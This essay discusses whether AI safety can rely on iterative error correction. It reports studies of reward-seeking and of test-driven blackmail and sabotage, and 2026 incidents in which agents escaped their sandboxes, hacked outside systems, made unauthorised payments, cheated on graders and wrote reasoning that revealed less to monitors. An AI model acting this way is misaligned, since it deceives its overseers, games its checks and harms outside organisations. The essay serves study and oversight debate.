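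In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to learn how to use it and safety concerns slow them down. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improved by practising, but they took over two decades because they could not practise freely on public roads.

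Real use also exposes mistakes that testing doesn't catch. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The failure was serious, but doctors could still diagnose patients without the tool.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of a factory. Some systems might behave well only until they had more power, but Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem".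 Developers can inspect a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception, and secure networks would limit the damage if these checks failed.

They therefore prefer resilience to precaution. Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), opposes sweeping restrictions on what companies may release. According to Downes, an education writer who disagrees with the essay, one of its objections is that such measures restrict people because of "anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones". This is close to Deutsch's complaint about precaution. A critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, so a slow start doesn't show that people will have as much time to adjust later.

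Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) applies the idea of error correction most directly. It compares developers to a child bowling for the first time, who will miss the pins unless somebody blocks the gutters. The essay argues that even if nobody can make an early AGI reliably safe at the first attempt, "we can solve the problem of catching and fixing misalignment".

### The first critical try

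Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, thinks that one of these attempts will leave no chance to fix anything. He calls it the first critical try. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he thinks people could make AGI safe if they had 100 years and unlimited retries. His position is compatible with Deutsch's principle of optimism, because Yudkowsky denies only that people will have the retries.

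Yudkowsky takes one of his examples from the history of neural networks. For decades, researchers built them with a complicated mathematical function that passed training signals poorly through many layers. Only later did they discover and adopt a much simpler function, which replaces every negative number with zero and works far better. Yudkowsky expects people to face the first critical try with methods as fragile as the early ones, because the simple and robust methods will come too late.

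The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, asks what would have to be true for such a try to occur. He ties it to the first moment when AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. He distinguishes four ways this could happen:

- A single system could take over by itself.
- Several systems could take over by coordinating.
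- Many systems could disempower people without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short time.
- The same thing could happen over a long time.

People might avoid the first of these by never letting one system become that powerful. Carlsmith thinks this is worth working towards, but thinks some of the others would be harder to avoid if very capable AI spread throughout the economy.

Carlsmith also doubts that a first critical try is as alarming as it sounds. Developers can learn from failures that don't kill everyone, for example by catching a system that tries and fails to take over. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as they did with the Moon landing, by practising where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough for the lessons to carry over. Carlsmith thinks the real worry is that AI developers may be unable to practise this way.

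Tests may reveal less about an AI system than they did about the rocket engines for the Moon landing. Engineers could test an engine on the ground, and being tested did not change how it burned. An AI system may detect that it is in a test and behave accordingly. Its good behaviour while it lacks the power to take over the world is also weak evidence of what it would do with that power.

### When the design loop fails

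In most fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong, and try again until it works. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth agrees that this would probably be enough for AI as long as people could see the problems, and he concludes that if AI does kill everyone, it will most likely be because this process failed. It might fail because events moved too fast, but the most difficult case is a fault hidden from the people looking for it.

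An invented example shows how repeated testing changes the faults that remain. Suppose that 90% of the serious faults in a system are visible, and each stage of testing has a 50% chance of finding any one of them. The other 10% are hidden, so testing never finds them. The share of all faults that remain after $k$ stages is

$$0.9 \times 0.5^k + 0.1.$$

After five stages, about 13% of the faults remain. Nearly four fifths of those are hidden, so another five stages would hardly reduce the total. Developers who judged safety by how rarely they found a new fault would become most confident when their tests could no longer find most of the remaining faults.

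Wentworth's argument helps people decide where to look for faults, but it doesn't establish how common or dangerous hidden faults are. Whether a fault is hidden can also change if someone invents a better test, just as X-rays let doctors see broken bones. So the debate depends partly on whether researchers can expose the faults that ordinary tests miss, and on whether developers then repair the cause or only the symptom. Two studies from 2026 are relevant to this debate.

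### Pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader often provides the reward by scoring what an AI model does. Developers want the model to learn the task, but it may instead learn to produce whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is a good example of a hidden fault because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that has learned the task whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

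The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One set said, for instance, that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leaders preferred single ones. The other set reversed the preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave. Let $R_1$ be the share of programs with double quotes when the grader supposedly likes them, and $R_2$ the share when it supposedly dislikes them. A positive value of

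$$R_1 - R_2$$

means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one means that it sides with the leaders. Simply telling the model what the grader wanted would have been less reliable, because it might have recognised the instruction as a test.

They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but did less well with a model trained to please users. They then applied it to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, which had received no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model favored the grader more at later stages. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the results changed much less.

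Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a task it could finish only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The left-hand column shows that the model's honesty had come to depend on what the grader supposedly wanted. An examiner who looked only at the right-hand column would miss this and conclude that training had made the model more honest, since it broke its promise 9% of the time instead of 24%. If developers had used the 9% as evidence that the model was ready for more responsibility, staged release would have led them to promote the wrong model.

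The evidence comes from only one training run of one family of models. Most of the tasks were short, and the trend was weak on some tasks. Training a model on false documents might also change it in unintended ways. Because the o3 stages had no safety training, the percentages don't measure how often any released product lies.

Højmark and colleagues nevertheless give error correction some support, because they found a way to detect a fault that ordinary testing would miss. They are unsure how long the method will work, since a more capable model might realise that somebody had planted its beliefs. A transcript in the paper already shows a model treating a conflict between grader and user as a test and siding with the user.

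### Training to the test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models, including its Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional story to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause and compared several remedies. They concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, which hadn't prepared it for situations where it could act on its own.

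The obvious remedy was to train the model on thousands of similar stories in which an AI resists temptation. Kutasov and colleagues measured the result on three kinds of fictional test, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4, with the amounts of training text in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the tests |
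|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Stories like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar stories, in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More stories of that kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The models in the last two rows have equally good results in the table, but they differed on a separate audit that covered a wider range of behaviour. Training on stories like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained to give advice did best overall, although its training was very unlike the test. In its training, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to think it through. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave,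 together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Popper would have recognised the problem with training on the test, because he wanted tests that a theory could well fail. Developers who train a model on cases like the test should expect it to pass whether or not its behaviour has improved elsewhere, so they learn little from the result. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky for the same reason. It makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it, so developers who try to fix one error this way can make the next one harder to notice.

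Their study is the best example here of error correction working as Popper described it. The researchers noticed a fault, compared explanations for it, tried several remedies, and checked them on a test they had held back. They also say that their audits can't rule out serious misbehaviour in situations they haven't tried, that most of the experiments used smaller models, and that nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence. They don't claim to have solved reward-seeking. If a model had learned to please graders, ethical training might mainly teach it what graders like to hear.

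### The incidents of 2026

Both studies took place under controlled conditions. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) also showed faults while their developers were trying to contain or monitor them.

In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them. They passed messages to one another, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

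Error correction failed at several points. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of what the team had seen. They repaired the affected system and let the tests resume, but agents regained internet access the day the rebuild was finished. OpenAI connected its models with the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

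OpenAI then investigated and found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The early repair had closed one way out but hadn't removed the agents' reasons to look for another. After the break-in, OpenAI locked away the main model responsible, delayed other training and expanded its monitoring.

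OpenAI also began to publish other cases under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October it had published 19, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Many were discovered only months after they happened. In one, a model made a payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. OpenAI discovered this in September, and by the time it published the case, it had a newer flagship model.

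Staged release requires people to learn from one stage before they start the next. A three-month delay would matter little in an industry that changed its product every ten years, but it matters more when products change quickly.

Other organisations were also slow to learn what had happened to them. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites the breach as a sign that serious incidents may go unreported. OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's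 rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

Anthropic had similar trouble. In October it reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. It described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic adopted this precaution after finding real faults, and limited it to the activity that had exposed outsiders to them. The suspension also has a drawback, since a model tested without access to the real internet may behave differently when it has access.

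### Two readings of the record

Supporters of staged release can point out that these faults appeared while the systems were still too weak to do lasting, large-scale damage. Developers learned of them, traced some of the causes and changed their methods. If agents had not had access to real networks until they were far more capable, the first break-in might have been much worse.

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and now teaches at Stanford, calls the idea that AI will rise up and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense" in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026). He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but not bite, though he considers agents different. He wants people to focus on near-term problems such as cybersecurity and product liability.

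The incidents support Kaplan to some extent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they resented people or wanted revenge. But a more capable agent that pursued an ordinary task just as persistently could do far greater harm without resenting anyone. Kaplan's view is a good reason to discount stories about vengeful machines, but it doesn't show that the errors will stay small.

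The record also weakens part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They expect the dangers of AI to come mainly from deployment, which businesses and regulators can slow down. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's internal tests, and the model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI did not intend to release. In their example, a robot's owners see it fail and then redesign it, but few people were watching OpenAI's agents when they failed, and the failure affected outsiders through a shared system.

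In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discussed an earlier disclosure and praised OpenAI for pausing internal use of a model to build new safeguards, and for describing the problem in detail. But he worried that people had come to expect misaligned models and to respond only when the misalignment interfered with a planned use. Better safeguards can stop a model from getting around its instructions in one setting while leaving it just as prone to do so in another. Kutasov and colleagues' first remedy had the same weakness.

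The tools developers use to detect faults are also unreliable. Forlini cites the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who thinks OpenAI's agents probably learned to cheat because scoring programs missed the cheating and rewarded it. In the latest of the 19 cases, from 6 October, the model that misbehaved was itself a grader, and it tried to upload fraudulent reports. Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning the models write as they work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found this reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour in its newer model, Astra. If that trend continued, developers could record fewer incidents because they had become worse at detecting them.

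*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and took some step to deceive. The catalogue includes only cases that someone detected, so we can't learn from it how many deceptions went unnoticed.

### Whether critics are protected

AI companies, like the rulers Popper wrote about, have a reason to avoid correcting themselves, because fixing a serious fault may delay a valuable product. Their critics therefore need access to the systems, freedom to publish what they find, and protection from the company they criticise.

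Companies have started to provide some of this. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's models behaved in the Hugging Face incident and published their own report. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of employees, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made a similar arrangement in November with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

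These arrangements are an improvement, because an outsider who reads only a company's own reports can find only the errors that the company already knows about. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of a break-in could help somebody repeat it. Anthropic compares the METR staff to examiners who work inside banks. But AI evaluators are there because the companies invited them, while bank examiners answer to a public regulator and cannot lose their access because a bank dislikes what they write.

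A dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI tests whether a company protects its internal critics. In October 2026 OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that, according to the company, an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

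Outsiders don't have the evidence to decide who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, and an employee can break a rule while raising a valid concern. But the dismissals' effect on criticism depends partly on what the remaining staff conclude from them. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If other employees now hesitate to tell an evaluator about a fault, the company will notice fewer of its errors, even if every dismissal was justified.

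Clear rules would help, such as a list of what staff may tell approved evaluators, as would an independent body to settle disputes. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents would also make outside evaluators and staff less dependent on a company's goodwill. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover incidents like OpenAI's. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026), OpenAI agreed that neither it nor other developers had a clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training and testing. Until they have one, each company decides which of its errors other people can examine.
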